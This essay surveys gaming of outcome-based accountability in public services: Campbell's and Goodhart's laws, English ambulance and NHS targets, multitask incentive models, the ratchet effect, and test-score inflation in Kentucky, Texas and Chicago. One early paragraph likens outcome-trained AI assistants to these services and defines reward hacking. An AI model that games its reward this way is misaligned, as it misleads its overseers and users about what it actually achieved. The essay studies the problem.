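# Gaming of outcome-based accountability in schools, hospitals and public services

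## Outcome-based accountability, gaming and Campbell's law

Outcome-based accountability means judging, paying or sanctioning a public service, or the people who work in it, by measured results. For example, a school may face closure over low test scores, or a hospital may lose income because too many of its discharged patients are readmitted. The idea won many advocates in Western governments from the 1980s, partly because it offered a way to hold services responsible for what citizens get out of them. A well-known weakness is that people who gain or lose by a number can often improve the number without improving the service, which is usually called gaming.

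The same problem now arises for AI assistants. According to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), many AI systems optimise metrics that stand in for a real-world objective. An outcome-trained assistant, whose training rewards come from measured results for the user rather than the user's immediate rating, would be in roughly the same position as the school or hospital. AI researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a model obtains high reward in ways its designers did not intend.

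### From purpose to stakes

Schemes of this kind start with a purpose, then add an indicator, a target and stakes, in that order. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of health targets, includes the example of English ambulance services in the early 2000s. The purpose was to reach people in immediate danger of dying before it was too late. The indicator, the number used to represent the desired result, was the share of "category A" (life-threatening) calls that an ambulance reached within eight minutes. The target, the level the indicator has to reach, was 75 per cent. The stakes are what the measured party gains or loses depending on the number, such as money, jobs, reputation or freedom from inspection.

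The ambulance target had existed since 1996, but reported performance jumped only when the government made the target a key part of each service's published rating in 2002–03.

Who records the data matters as much as who sets the target. Central government set the 75 per cent target, but the ambulance services recorded the calls and times, and they did so inconsistently. Category A covered fewer than 10 per cent of emergency calls in some services and more than half in others, and it was unclear when the clock should start. The organisations being assessed supplied much of the data behind their own ratings, and nobody audited those data systematically. Schools are often in a similar position, since an outside body writes the test but the school's own teachers hand it out and collect the answer sheets.

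Indicators vary in quality even when nobody games them. Bevan and Hood borrow a distinction between "dials", which give a reliable reading, and "tin openers", which only suggest where to investigate. A hospital's crude death rate is a tin opener because it may be high due to poor care or because patients were very ill when they arrived. Most indicators are tin openers, and there are no usable data for a good part of what a hospital does. Rewarding or penalising hospitals on the part that can be measured assumes that it represents their overall performance.

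Five schemes have drawn much of the research, two in American schools and three in health care.

- **Chicago.** In 1996 the city's public school system began to put schools on probation when too few pupils reached national norms in reading. It also held back pupils in certain grades who scored below a minimum.
- **The No Child Left Behind Act.** This US federal law of 2002 made states test pupils in reading and mathematics every year from grade 3 to grade 8. Schools that missed rising targets for the share of "proficient" pupils faced escalating sanctions.
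- **England's star ratings.** From 2001 the Department of Health gave each organisation in the National Health Service (NHS) a single published score, which it built from about 50 kinds of targets, and a bad score put managers' jobs at risk. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no such ratings, which gives researchers a comparison.
- **The US readmission penalty.** Since 2012 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, has cut payments to hospitals whose patients return within 30 days more often than expected.
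- **Family doctors' performance pay.** From 2004 British general practices earned a sizeable part of their income by scoring points on well over a hundred quality indicators, many of which drew on the practices' own records.

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of the weakness comes from Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on methods for evaluating social programmes. In *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, a paper that had circulated since the mid-1970s, Campbell (1979) proposed that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. This is now called Campbell's law. Campbell spoke of laws in the plural, and the statement does contain two claims, one about the indicator and one about the process.

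Police clearance rates, the proportion of crimes solved, show both effects. Campbell took this example from Jerome Skolnick's fieldwork. Departments under pressure to raise the rate made it inaccurate by not recording some complaints, or by recording them only after solving the crime. The pressure also distorted plea bargaining, and better record-keeping would not have repaired that harm to justice. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, and confessing to more of them helped him more. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false.

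Campbell gave other examples. In an employment office, staff rated by the number of people they interviewed held quick, useless interviews, and staff rated by job placements concentrated on the clients who were easiest to place. In Texarkana, private contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to questions from the final test. They argued in their defence that everyone had agreed to define the goal as a higher score on that test. During the Vietnam War, the American military introduced the "body count" as a more cautious and checkable figure than the inflated casualty estimates it replaced. Commanders then began rating units by it, and having bodies to count became a military aim. Campbell partly blamed this for the My Lai massacre.

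The comparison that comes closest to testing Campbell's law is between Chicago's vote counts and its census figures. People trusted the census but not the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had made little use of the census.

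Campbell described the evidence for the law as mostly anecdotal. It consists largely of cases noticed because something had gone wrong, so it cannot show how common or how large the corruption is. In the paper, Campbell also considered the US cost-of-living index relatively immune to distortion, even though it was already an established tool for decisions, and asked for research into how such indicators avoid distortion. The law is therefore best read as saying that attaching stakes to an indicator creates pressure to corrupt it. It does not follow that every such indicator becomes worthless, or that the gains it records are fake.

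People often cite Goodhart's law for the same idea. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, was talking about the money supply. In the early 1970s central banks looked for a measure of money that had moved steadily with national income, then tried to steer inflation by controlling it. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart (2006) states the law in *The ECB and the Conduct of Monetary Policy* as the claim that a statistical pattern seen in past data tends to break down when policymakers try to use it for control. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, describes the original remark as a throwaway line at a conference in Sydney, based on only limited observation. Marilyn Strathern later restated the law in its best-known form, that a measure which becomes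 a target "ceases to be a good measure".

Campbell's law and Goodhart's law overlap but are not the same. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, says Campbell was concerned with people who change their behaviour to exploit a metric, while Goodhart was concerned with an inference about a system that stops holding when the rules change. Goodhart's law can operate without cheating, as when banks and their customers adapt to a new policy and an earlier correlation disappears. Campbell's law involves people who are measured and have something to lose, so it fits schools and hospitals better. Campbell also seems to have stated his law first. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, add that later writers have used Goodhart's term so broadly that its meaning is perhaps no longer clear.

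John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, by contrast, treat both laws as cases of one mechanism, "proxy failure". They argue that rewarding or selecting by an imperfect stand-in for a goal creates a pressure that tends to make the stand-in worse. They note that the failure is often only partial, and its extent is what matters most when deciding whether to keep a target.

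The blog account also argues that authorities want to show success on the targets they set, and may go easy on manipulation when they notice it. Bevan and Hood raise the same suspicion about the English health targets, where ministers who had promised shorter waits had little reason to look hard at the waiting-time figures.

### What counts as gaming

Gaming means raising an indicator in ways that do not serve, or that even harm, the purpose behind it. Much of it is legal. Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, recall a cartoon from the Soviet magazine *Krokodil* in which a nail factory with a target in tons produces a single enormous nail. The nail is real and no rule forbids it, but it isn't what anyone wanted the factory to make.

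Scholars disagree about what counts as gaming. Hood and Piotrowska exclude plain fabrication, which they compare to tax evasion, whereas they compare gaming to tax avoidance, which works through loopholes. Bevan and Hood include the manipulation of data. Their wider definition is more useful for comparing services, because falsifying a record and reclassifying a case affect the number in much the same way, happen under the same pressure, and can be hard to tell apart. When a dispatcher "corrects" a response time from eight and a half minutes to just under eight, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the dispatcher fixed a clock error or made up the time.

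Indicators also improve because services get better. A hospital that hires more nurses and moves patients through faster will report shorter waits. Some cases involve both gaming and real improvement. English emergency departments reportedly brought in extra staff while the government was measuring their waiting times. Bevan and Hood class this as gaming, although patients who came in then may well have been treated faster.

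Honest reporting errors are also common, and they are distinct from gaming. When the Audit Commission, a public auditor, made spot checks at 41 English hospital trusts in 2002, it found reporting errors at 19 of them but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three. Honest errors may still favour the hospital when its results have consequences. If staff double-check only the bad figures, they will bias the hospital's reported results in its favour without intending to deceive anyone.

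Gaming makes a rising indicator hard to interpret. As Hood and Piotrowska explain, once people have an incentive to report a higher or lower figure, any reported change combines a change in the real quantity with a change in how people report it, so figures from before and after the incentive are no longer comparable. If the incentive was there from the beginning, there may never have been an undistorted figure. Collecting the same data for longer does not solve this problem, but it helps to have an audit test, which is a second measure of the same result with no stakes attached.

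### What a met target can mean

Suppose a hospital reports that it has met the target for seeing emergency patients within four hours. Bevan and Hood describe four situations that would produce such a report:

- All is well, in the emergency department and everywhere else.
- Emergency patients do get seen quickly, but care that nobody measures has become unacceptably bad.
- The hospital has met the number against its purpose, for example by leaving patients in ambulances outside until staff are sure of seeing them within four hours of the door.
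- The hospital missed the target and hid the fact, by exploiting a vague definition or by making up data.

A health ministry that sees only the indicator cannot tell which of these it is looking at. It would also have to know something about the people reporting the figures, whom Bevan and Hood sort into four types by motive.

"Saints" report their own failures, even where they do not share all of the government's goals. In 2000 St George's, a London hospital trust, twice drew attention to runs of poor results in its heart and lung transplant programme and then chose to suspend the work. "Honest triers" broadly share the government's goals. They neither advertise their failures nor disguise them in the data. Bevan and Hood's example is the Bristol Royal Infirmary in the 1990s, which made no attempt to conceal very high death rates in its children's heart surgery. "Reactive gamers" share the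 goals too, but will game a target if they have a reason and an opportunity. When the government wanted family doctors to see patients within 48 hours, many places stopped taking bookings more than 48 hours ahead. "Rational maniacs" do not share the goals and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. Bevan and Hood's example is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998 and who seems to have been able to stop when he was close to being suspected.

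Shipman is such an extreme case that the fourth type tells us little about ordinary hospitals. The practical questions are how many organisations fall under the middle two types and whether targets move them from one to the other. Bevan and Hood could not give a distribution, because nobody had looked systematically. In the scattered inquiries they collected, between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations appeared to be gaming. They also suspected that the share was growing, by a process they compare to Gresham's law that bad money drives out good. Honest organisations would see gamers get better ratings and learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. The evidence for that trend is thin, but if they are right, the same hospital could be an "honest trier" in one year and a "reactive gamer" in another, depending on the stakes.

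Honest reporting does not guarantee good care. Bristol reported its figures honestly, but its child patients were dying at a very high rate. According to Bevan and Hood, none of the failures at Bristol, at St George's or in Shipman's practice would have damaged a star rating, because the ratings did not count those kinds of deaths.

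## Why rewarding a measured part of a job shifts effort

A target can distort a service even when everyone in it reports honestly. Staff have limited time, so a reward for one part of the job gives them a reason to take time from the others. The standard account of this problem is *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), in which the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom asked how an employer should pay a worker who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them.

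One of their main examples was a dispute over paying American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. Earlier economic models could not easily explain the opponents' position because they assumed the worker had only one task. With one task, a stronger reward produces more work, and its main drawback is that the worker's pay depends partly on luck.

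### Limited effort and unmeasured tasks

In the simplest version of the model, an hour of work is equally tiring whatever the worker spends it on. The worker is willing to do a certain amount for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how it is divided between the measured and unmeasured tasks, so the employer can ask for a sensible mix. Suppose the employer then adds a bonus for the measured task. Only hours spent on that task earn extra pay, so the worker spends all of them there. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the bonus leaves the employer with nothing of value. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract in this case is a fixed wage with no bonus, even for a worker who is indifferent to risk.

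They apply this to home renovation. A builder's punctuality is easy to measure, but courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice are not. Homeowners' contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often do, and commercial buyers are better able to specify and check quality. The comparison fits the model but doesn't prove it because, as Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge, homeowners also tend to change the design midway, which would cancel a deadline.

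Hours are not usually so interchangeable, and the result is less drastic when they aren't. If we ignore measurement error, the best reward rate for teaching basic skills in the more general model is

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking. C₁₂ is how much extra effort on one raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of further effort on higher-order thinking rises as the teacher does more of it. If the two compete for the teacher's time, C₁₂ is positive and the best rate is lower than B₁, and can fall to zero even if the test is perfectly reliable. If they help each other, perhaps because students who read fluently are easier to teach to argue, C₁₂ is negative and the reward should be stronger.

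Much depends on whether the tasks actually compete. *Playing the Game of Outcomes-based Performance Management* (Lowe and Wilson, 2017) describes a study of English emergency departments in which Steven Kelman and John Friedman looked for the side effects that critics of the waiting-time target had predicted, and found none. One reason Kelman and Friedman suggested was that doing well on waiting times may have helped with the rest of the work.

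Employers could reward the neglected task too, using whatever rough measure is available, but *Misaligned Agents* (2026) argues that a stronger reward on a poor measure would make the gaming worse, and that employers can do more by choosing carefully whom they put in charge. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest splitting the job. One teacher could teach basic skills with a bonus for results, while another taught reasoning on a flat salary. This would be harder in other services, since a family doctor can't easily hand the unmeasured part of a consultation to a colleague.

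Some services should therefore suit payment by results better than others. In *Does Performance Monitoring Work?*, Burgess, Propper and Wilson (2002) use the political scientist James Q. Wilson's classification, which depends on whether managers can observe staff's work and its results. Managers can observe both in a postal service or a tax office, but neither very well in much police work, where officers can adjust their work to the figures without necessarily serving the public any better. Burgess and colleagues also cite the economist Avinash Dixit, who argued that strong financial rewards suit public services less than private firms because public servants answer to several masters who want different things.

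### The best reward rate

How strong should the reward be when the indicator is only partly right? A simpler model, which Feltham and Xie published in 1994 and Baker developed in the early 2000s, gives an exact answer. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, sets it out with these ingredients:

- The worker chooses a list of actions, a, which records the amount of effort on each task.
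- The true value is b·a, meaning that we multiply each action by what it is really worth and add up the results.
- The indicator is p·a, where p lists how much each action moves the indicator.
- The worker receives β for each point on the indicator.
- Effort costs the worker ½|a|², which is half the sum of the squared actions, so each extra unit costs more than the last.

Each additional unit of an action earns the worker β times its effect on the indicator. The worker adds units until the cost of another equals that reward, which gives a = βp. The true values in b do not affect this choice. They matter only to the employer, who can influence the worker only by changing β.

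The surplus is the true value minus the cost of effort. The bonus cancels out because it only moves money from one party to the other. Putting a = βp into the surplus gives β(b·p) − ½β²|p|², which is highest when

β = b·p / |p|²

Suppose a teacher can teach or drill pupils on test questions. Teaching is worth 1 per unit and drilling is worth nothing, so b = (1, 0). Each unit of teaching raises the score by 1 and each unit of drilling raises it by 2, so p = (1, 2). Then b·p = 1 and |p|² = 5, so the best rate is 1/5, or 0.2.

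| Reward | Teaching | Drilling | Indicator | True value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 per point (best rate) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 per point | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 per point | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 per unit of teaching | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At a rate of 1, the indicator rises to 5, but the true value is only 1 and the effort costs 2.5. Any rate above 0.4 is worse than no reward. The first and last rows have the same indicator score, although pupils get five times as much teaching in the last.

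The example is artificial in two ways. The teacher does nothing without a bonus, which is plainly wrong for most teachers. The teacher also never teaches less as the reward rises, because drilling does not make teaching any harder. The damage here is wasted effort, whereas in Holmstrom and Milgrom's version the teaching would suffer. Both could happen in a real school.

Even the best rate recovers only a fifth of the 0.5 that direct payment for teaching would achieve. That fraction depends on the angle between b and p. If they point the same way, nothing is lost, and if they are at right angles, the best reward is zero. Budde shows that when the tasks are independent and equally hard, the share of the surplus an employer can keep is the squared cosine of the angle. In one of Budde's examples, a misaligned measure preserves half of the possible surplus if the tasks are independent, but three-quarters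 if effort on one makes the other easier.

Random variation in the indicator further weakens the case for strong rewards if the worker dislikes risk. The denominator becomes |p|² + rσ², where r is how strongly the worker dislikes risk and σ² is the variance of the random part. Small schools should therefore get weaker rewards than large ones, because their average scores vary more from year to year.

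The model also gives a reason for Campbell's law. *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2006) cites Baker's example of a school system that gives standardised tests without using the scores to motivate teachers. The scores seem informative, but once they affect pay, teachers have a reason to drill students for the tests. The paper adds that abolishing the bonus may not remove that reason, because good scores can still suggest that a teacher is talented and lead to a later pay rise or a more desirable class. β therefore stands for all the stakes attached to the scores, not only the bonus.

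### The ratchet effect

Authorities often base next year's target on this year's result. This gives staff a reason to hold back, because a good result earns a reward but also makes the next target harder. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called this way of setting targets an almost universal feature of economic planning.

Suppose a factory director earns 1,000 roubles for every percentage point above target, and planners set each target equal to the previous year's output. An extra point this year earns 1,000 roubles but raises next year's target by a point, which cuts next year's bonus by the same amount. Extra output brings no lasting gain until the director's final year in the job.

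Soviet directors had strong reasons to reach the plan but little reason to go far beyond it. Harrison's *Forging Success* (2010) cites Joseph Berliner's research from the 1950s, which reported that a director who missed a month's plan by one percentage point lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of basic salary. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove's remark that a wise director fulfils the plan "105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". Berliner's informants also described "borrowing" output from the next period to meet the current plan, which got them their bonus but left them further behind the following month.

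This evidence doesn't show how much output was lost to the ratchet, since nobody recorded what a factory could have produced. *The Ratchet* (1983) addressed the question with a model of the standard Soviet bonus rules, in which a manager who wanted the largest total bonus over time would typically, but not always, keep production below capacity.

Better evidence comes from American schools. In *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, Macartney (2015) studied value-added targets, which judge a school by its pupils' progress from their earlier scores. A pupil's high score this year therefore makes next year's target harder. After grade 5, a school that continues to grade 8 has to meet that harder target itself, while a school that ends at grade 5 leaves it to the pupil's next school. Macartney used these differences in grade span to test for a ratchet effect and found that schools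 distorted their classroom effort less when they had less time left with their pupils. Most of the effect came from how hard teachers worked, and less of it from moving teachers between classes.

But the ratchet is not inevitable. *The Ratchet Effect*, a study of annual surveys of high-level managers from 2011 to 2019, found that targets rose after good results, but that managers who had done well still tended to find their next target easier. The study therefore rejected the idea that the increases punished them. The pattern was clearer where long-term promises were more credible. Rising targets alone are therefore not enough to show a ratchet effect. It also matters whether staff can trust the authority not to take back everything they gain. Governments may find it harder to earn that trust because their ministers and priorities change often.

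An authority can avoid the ratchet by giving every organisation the same fixed target, but this creates the separate problems of a cut-off. Bevan and Hood point out that organisations already above the target can relax, while the rest concentrate on reaching it. Organisations may also bargain for easy targets. Bevan and Hood cite a claim that this happened with several of the British government's public spending targets after 1998.

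### Displaced motivation

The models so far take people's motives as given, but rewards may change them. Julian Le Grand, a British scholar of social policy, calls public-spirited staff "knights" and self-interested staff "knaves". Burgess and colleagues describe his worry that large financial rewards could turn doctors from knights into knaves, or at least make them behave more like knaves. A doctor who used to phone worried patients after hours might come to see those calls as unpaid work. Rewards could also attract a different kind of recruit, which would change the service even if nobody's character changed.

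If Le Grand is right, bonuses are more dangerous than the multitask model suggests. Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for a fixed wage depends on people being willing to do a fair amount of useful work without a bonus. A reward that destroyed this willingness would reduce unmeasured work even where staff had plenty of time for it, and cancelling the reward might not restore the willingness.

Neglect of unrewarded tasks doesn't show that anyone's motives have changed, because the multitask model predicts the same neglect with motives held constant. Burgess and colleagues also report evidence that public employees care about more than their bonuses, and Le Grand accepts that most people have mixed motives. Even the Soviet system had what Berliner called "heroic periods", which he thought were exceptional, when many people gave planners accurate information even though this could bring them harder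 targets. The evidence so far makes a stronger case for shifted effort than for displaced motivation. Showing that a reward has displaced motivation requires evidence about what people do after the reward ends.

### Predictions that the evidence can test

These theories have different consequences, which researchers can look for in real services:

- If staff are putting effort into actions that move only the indicator, it should rise by more than an audit test of the same result. The gap should widen as the stakes grow. Similar gains on both would suggest that the indicator is well aligned with its purpose.
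- Work that nobody measures should decline where it competes for the same hours, and hold steady or improve where the tasks help each other.
- Under a ratchet, organisations should beat their targets by small margins and hold back less when they will not have to meet the next target.
- If a reward has only shifted effort, unmeasured work should recover when the reward ends. If it has displaced motivation, that work should stay below its original level.

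*Subjective versus Objective Incentives* (2022) describes an 18-month trial of different types of raise in 234 private schools in Pakistan. Some schools gave every teacher a 5 per cent raise, while others gave raises of 0 to 10 per cent based on either pupils' test scores or a manager's rating. If the multitask model is right, raises based on test scores should distort teaching more than raises based on ratings from managers who can see the parts of the job that the test misses.

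## Teaching to the test and inflated scores

Schools are a good place to compare an indicator with an audit test because pupils often sit more than one test of the same subject. Score inflation is the part of a score gain that does not reflect better knowledge of the subject.

### Why tests can be coached

A test contains a few dozen questions on a subject that could supply thousands. Like an opinion poll, it uses a small sample to estimate the whole. A poll would be useless if a party knew in advance which voters the pollster would call. According to Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, most large tests have a similar weakness, because they sample only a small part of the subject, and much the same part each year.

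Suppose that ten topics matter equally and the test always covers the same four. A teacher moves lesson time to those four, and pupils improve by 10 points on each but get worse by 5 points on each of the other six. The test score rises by 10 points, while knowledge of the whole subject rises by (4 × 10 − 6 × 5) / 10 = 1 point. The pupils really are better at the four tested topics, but anyone who treats the score as a measure of the whole subject wrongly assumes that they improved as much on the other six.

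Teachers can respond to pressure for higher scores in several ways, and Koretz separates them by their effect on what a score means:

- **Teaching more or better.** Teachers may spend more time on instruction, work harder or find better methods. Gains from these changes are usually real.
- **Reallocation.** Teachers may move time towards material that the test emphasises. This is good if the material deserves more time, but it inflates scores if the neglected material also matters.
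- **Coaching.** Teachers may prepare pupils for incidental features of the test, such as the format of the questions or the details of the marking scheme.
- **Cheating.** Staff may give pupils the answers or alter their answer sheets.

As an example of coaching, Koretz cites a preparation book for the Massachusetts tests that advised pupils to memorise the most common whole-number ratios for the sides of a right-angled triangle, such as 3:4:5. Pupils who did so could answer some questions on Pythagoras' theorem without understanding it. Coaching therefore makes a score misleading even about the topics tested, whereas reallocation makes it misleading only about the topics left out.

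Test questions recur often enough to make teaching to the test worthwhile. Koretz describes a study he did with Holcombe and Jennings of mathematics tests in New York and Massachusetts from 2006 to 2008. Over the three years, New York's eighth-grade tests covered only 58 per cent of the state's curriculum standards, compared with 90 per cent in Massachusetts. New York asked about angles and parallel lines six times in four years, but never tested whether pupils understood that the same numerical information can appear as arithmetic, algebra or a graph. Of 12 questions on percentages over five years, 11 took one of two forms. Four of the five questions on scientific notation asked pupils to pick the largest of four numbers, all written as powers of ten. A pupil could get these right by looking for the biggest exponent, without knowing what an exponent is.

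Evidence that questions were predictable doesn't prove that teachers exploited them. Koretz cites later work by Jennings and Bearak that comes closer to proving it, because it found larger gains on material that had carried more weight in previous years' tests.

Testing agencies have reasons to keep tests predictable. Reusing old questions as templates is cheaper than writing new ones, and surprises on an important exam bring protests from parents and teachers. Similar questions also make scores easier to compare from year to year. This makes the trend in scores more precise, but the trend may reflect growing familiarity with the test rather than better knowledge of the subject.

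### How an audit test works

Because an audit test carries no stakes, teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for its particular questions. Researchers in the United States often use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) as an audit test. It is a federal test that samples pupils in every state and does not report scores for individual pupils or schools.

To compare tests with different scales, researchers express gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. Suppose that scores rise by 0.40 standard deviations on the test with stakes and by 0.10 on the audit test. The share of the gain that did not carry over is

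(0.40 − 0.10) / 0.40 = 0.75

or three-quarters. If scores follow a bell curve, the first test shows an average pupil moving from the 50th percentile to about the 66th, while the second shows a move to about the 54th.

That three-quarters could have causes other than inflation. The two tests may cover different content, so a school that follows its state's curriculum closely could make real progress that the audit test doesn't measure. The mix of pupils taking each test may change. If many pupils already get nearly full marks on one test, they have little room to improve on it.

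Pupils may also try less hard on a test when nothing depends on the result. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, argue that this should not distort the comparison of gains much, because effort that is equally low every year lowers every year's score alike. But if the stakes make pupils try harder on the high-stakes test, their scores on it would rise even if they had learned nothing new.

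### A district changes its test

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) was the first direct study of score inflation. It examined a large, poor urban school district that had used one commercial test until 1986 and then switched to another. In 1990 Koretz, Linn and colleagues gave the old test to 840 third-grade pupils in 36 of the district's schools. The scores below are for mathematics in the median school, in school years and months, so 3.7 is the national average for a third-grade pupil in the spring.

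| Year | Test | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Old test, in its last year of official use | 4.25 |
| 1987 | New test, in its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | New test, in its fourth year | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Old test, given by the researchers | 3.8 |

The official results dipped in 1987 and then fully recovered. But on the old test, which the schools no longer used, pupils in 1990 were about four months behind those of 1986. Using more recent national norms for the old test widened the gap between the two tests in 1990 to about six months. The schools seemed to have improved on the new test while getting worse at the old one.

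To check whether pupils had made little effort on a test that didn't count, the researchers gave a different sample another version of the district's current test a few weeks after the official one. These pupils scored within one month of schooling, or two percentile points, of their earlier results, so low motivation cannot explain much of the gap. Another group took a specially written test with the same content but different kinds of question. After an adjustment for the test's difficulty, they scored 15 percentile points lower in mathematics and 7 lower in reading than on the district's test.

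The reading results were less consistent. Scores on the old test had dropped by about four months since 1986, but in 1990 the median school did about equally well on both tests.

This district did not attach formal rewards or penalties to its scores, but teachers still felt strong pressure to raise them, and Koretz argues that such pressure is enough to inflate scores. Studies of this kind are rare, partly because districts have little to gain from them. Koretz and colleagues had to promise the district anonymity, and another district withdrew weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences of being identified.

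### Kentucky and Texas against the national test

Kentucky's state test was well suited to an audit against NAEP because the legislature had required it to follow NAEP's framework. The state introduced the test in the early 1990s, with rewards and sanctions for schools. Koretz reports that within two years, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test and not at all on NAEP. After three years, gains in mathematics were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP. Kentucky's test relied mainly on written answers and practical tasks instead of multiple choice, but this evidently did not prevent score inflation.

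Some improvement may have taken longer to appear. Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP rose between 1994 and 1998, but critics suspected that the state had got this result by excluding more pupils with disabilities. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar pupils who had taken the state test, and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. The early state scores were therefore a poor guide to what pupils had learned by 1994, but this doesn't show that the reform failed.

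Scores on Texas's state test rose so much in the 1990s that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the test to graduate from high school, and the results also affected evaluations of teachers and head teachers. Klein and colleagues compared the gains with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-grade pupils improved in reading by 0.31 standard deviations on the state test but by 0.13 on NAEP, so nearly three-fifths of their gain did not appear on NAEP. Black and Hispanic pupils made larger gains on the state test, up to 0.49, but only about 0.15 on NAEP.

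The gap between black and white pupils' scores also shrank substantially on the state test while growing slightly on NAEP, and by 1998 it was about half as large on the state test as on NAEP. Klein and colleagues thought that schools with many poor and minority pupils might be doing the most test preparation. They also noted that some pupils were already near full marks on the state test, which would make the gap look smaller than it was.

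Texas did make real progress in one area, fourth-grade mathematics, where NAEP scores rose by between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations from 1992 to 1996, depending on the group. This was well above the national increase. An earlier study from RAND, where Klein and colleagues worked, had been more favourable to Texas overall. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* explains that the earlier study used all seven NAEP tests from 1990 to 1996 and adjusted for pupils' backgrounds, while Klein and colleagues included the 1998 results and did not adjust for background. The studies differ on how much Texas improved compared with other states, but neither suggests that pupils learned as much as the state test scores implied.

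Klein and colleagues also gave other tests to about 2,000 pupils in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests tended to do well on the others, but school averages on these tests had almost no relationship to averages on the state test. This result deserves little weight because, according to Education Next, the schools were not a representative sample, and across all Texas schools the state test showed the usual pattern of lower scores in poorer schools.

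### What improved in Chicago

In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, Jacob (2002) followed individual pupils in Chicago before and after the city began putting low-scoring schools on probation and holding back pupils who failed. Compared with cities that had no similar policy, such as St Louis and Milwaukee, Chicago's scores on the high-stakes test rose by about 0.35 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.25 in reading. The lowest-scoring schools, which were most at risk of probation, improved most. Jacob found no matching jump on the Illinois state test, where Chicago's scores had already been rising and continued to rise.

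The Illinois test was an imperfect audit. Newspapers published its results, and the state used them to put weak schools on a watch list. It was arguably the more important test in Chicago until the city changed its policy. Teachers may then have shifted their preparation from the Illinois test to the other one, which would have held down Illinois scores.

Jacob could also compare answers to identical questions, because the city had used the same version of its own test in 1994, 1996 and 1998. The share of correct answers in mathematics rose by 3.9 percentage points for basic skills, such as arithmetic, but by only 1.7 points for more complex skills, such as estimation and word problems. It rose by nearly 5.7 points for calculations with fractions and hardly at all for word problems with several steps. Basic skills made up a larger share of the city's test than of the Illinois test, and they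 are probably easier to drill.

In reading, by contrast, pupils improved about equally on every type of question, but their gains were much larger towards the end of the test, at 6.7 points on the last fifth of the questions compared with 3.6 on the first fifth. Jacob attributes this to pupils concentrating for longer because the result mattered to them. Such gains involve neither cheating nor narrow teaching, but they wouldn't show that pupils had become better readers. Extra guessing could account for at most 10 to 15 per cent of the overall gains, and altered answer sheets for very little.

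### Time lost to untested subjects

Schools can also move teaching time from untested subjects to tested ones. This does not inflate scores in the tested subjects, since pupils who have more mathematics lessons may well learn more mathematics. But they learn less in the other subjects, and mathematics scores do not show that loss.

In Chicago, gains in mathematics and reading were two to four times as large as gains in science and social studies, which carried no stakes. Jacob found that lower-achieving pupils gained less than their classmates in the two subjects without stakes, which suggests that schools shifted these pupils' time in particular toward mathematics and reading. Jacob also cites a survey by Koretz and Barron of elementary teachers in Kentucky, which tested mathematics and science in different grades. Teachers gave each subject more time in the grade where the state tested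 it, for no obvious educational reason.

These findings fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction that rewards draw effort away from unrewarded tasks. But the Chicago results are milder than the simplest version of their model suggests, because scores in science and social studies still rose. Better reading may have helped pupils in both subjects.

### Evidence that pupils gained

Some researchers reject the idea that high stakes inflate scores. Phelps (2017), in *The "Teaching to the Test" Family of Fallacies*, treats it as a popular mistake and traces the dispute to the 1980s, when the doctor John Cannell found that every state using nationally normed tests reported above-average scores. The 1991 district study gives Phelps some support, because it shows that scores can become inflated without formal sanctions. But the gaps in Kentucky, Texas and Chicago, which appeared under real sanctions,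 are hard to dismiss.

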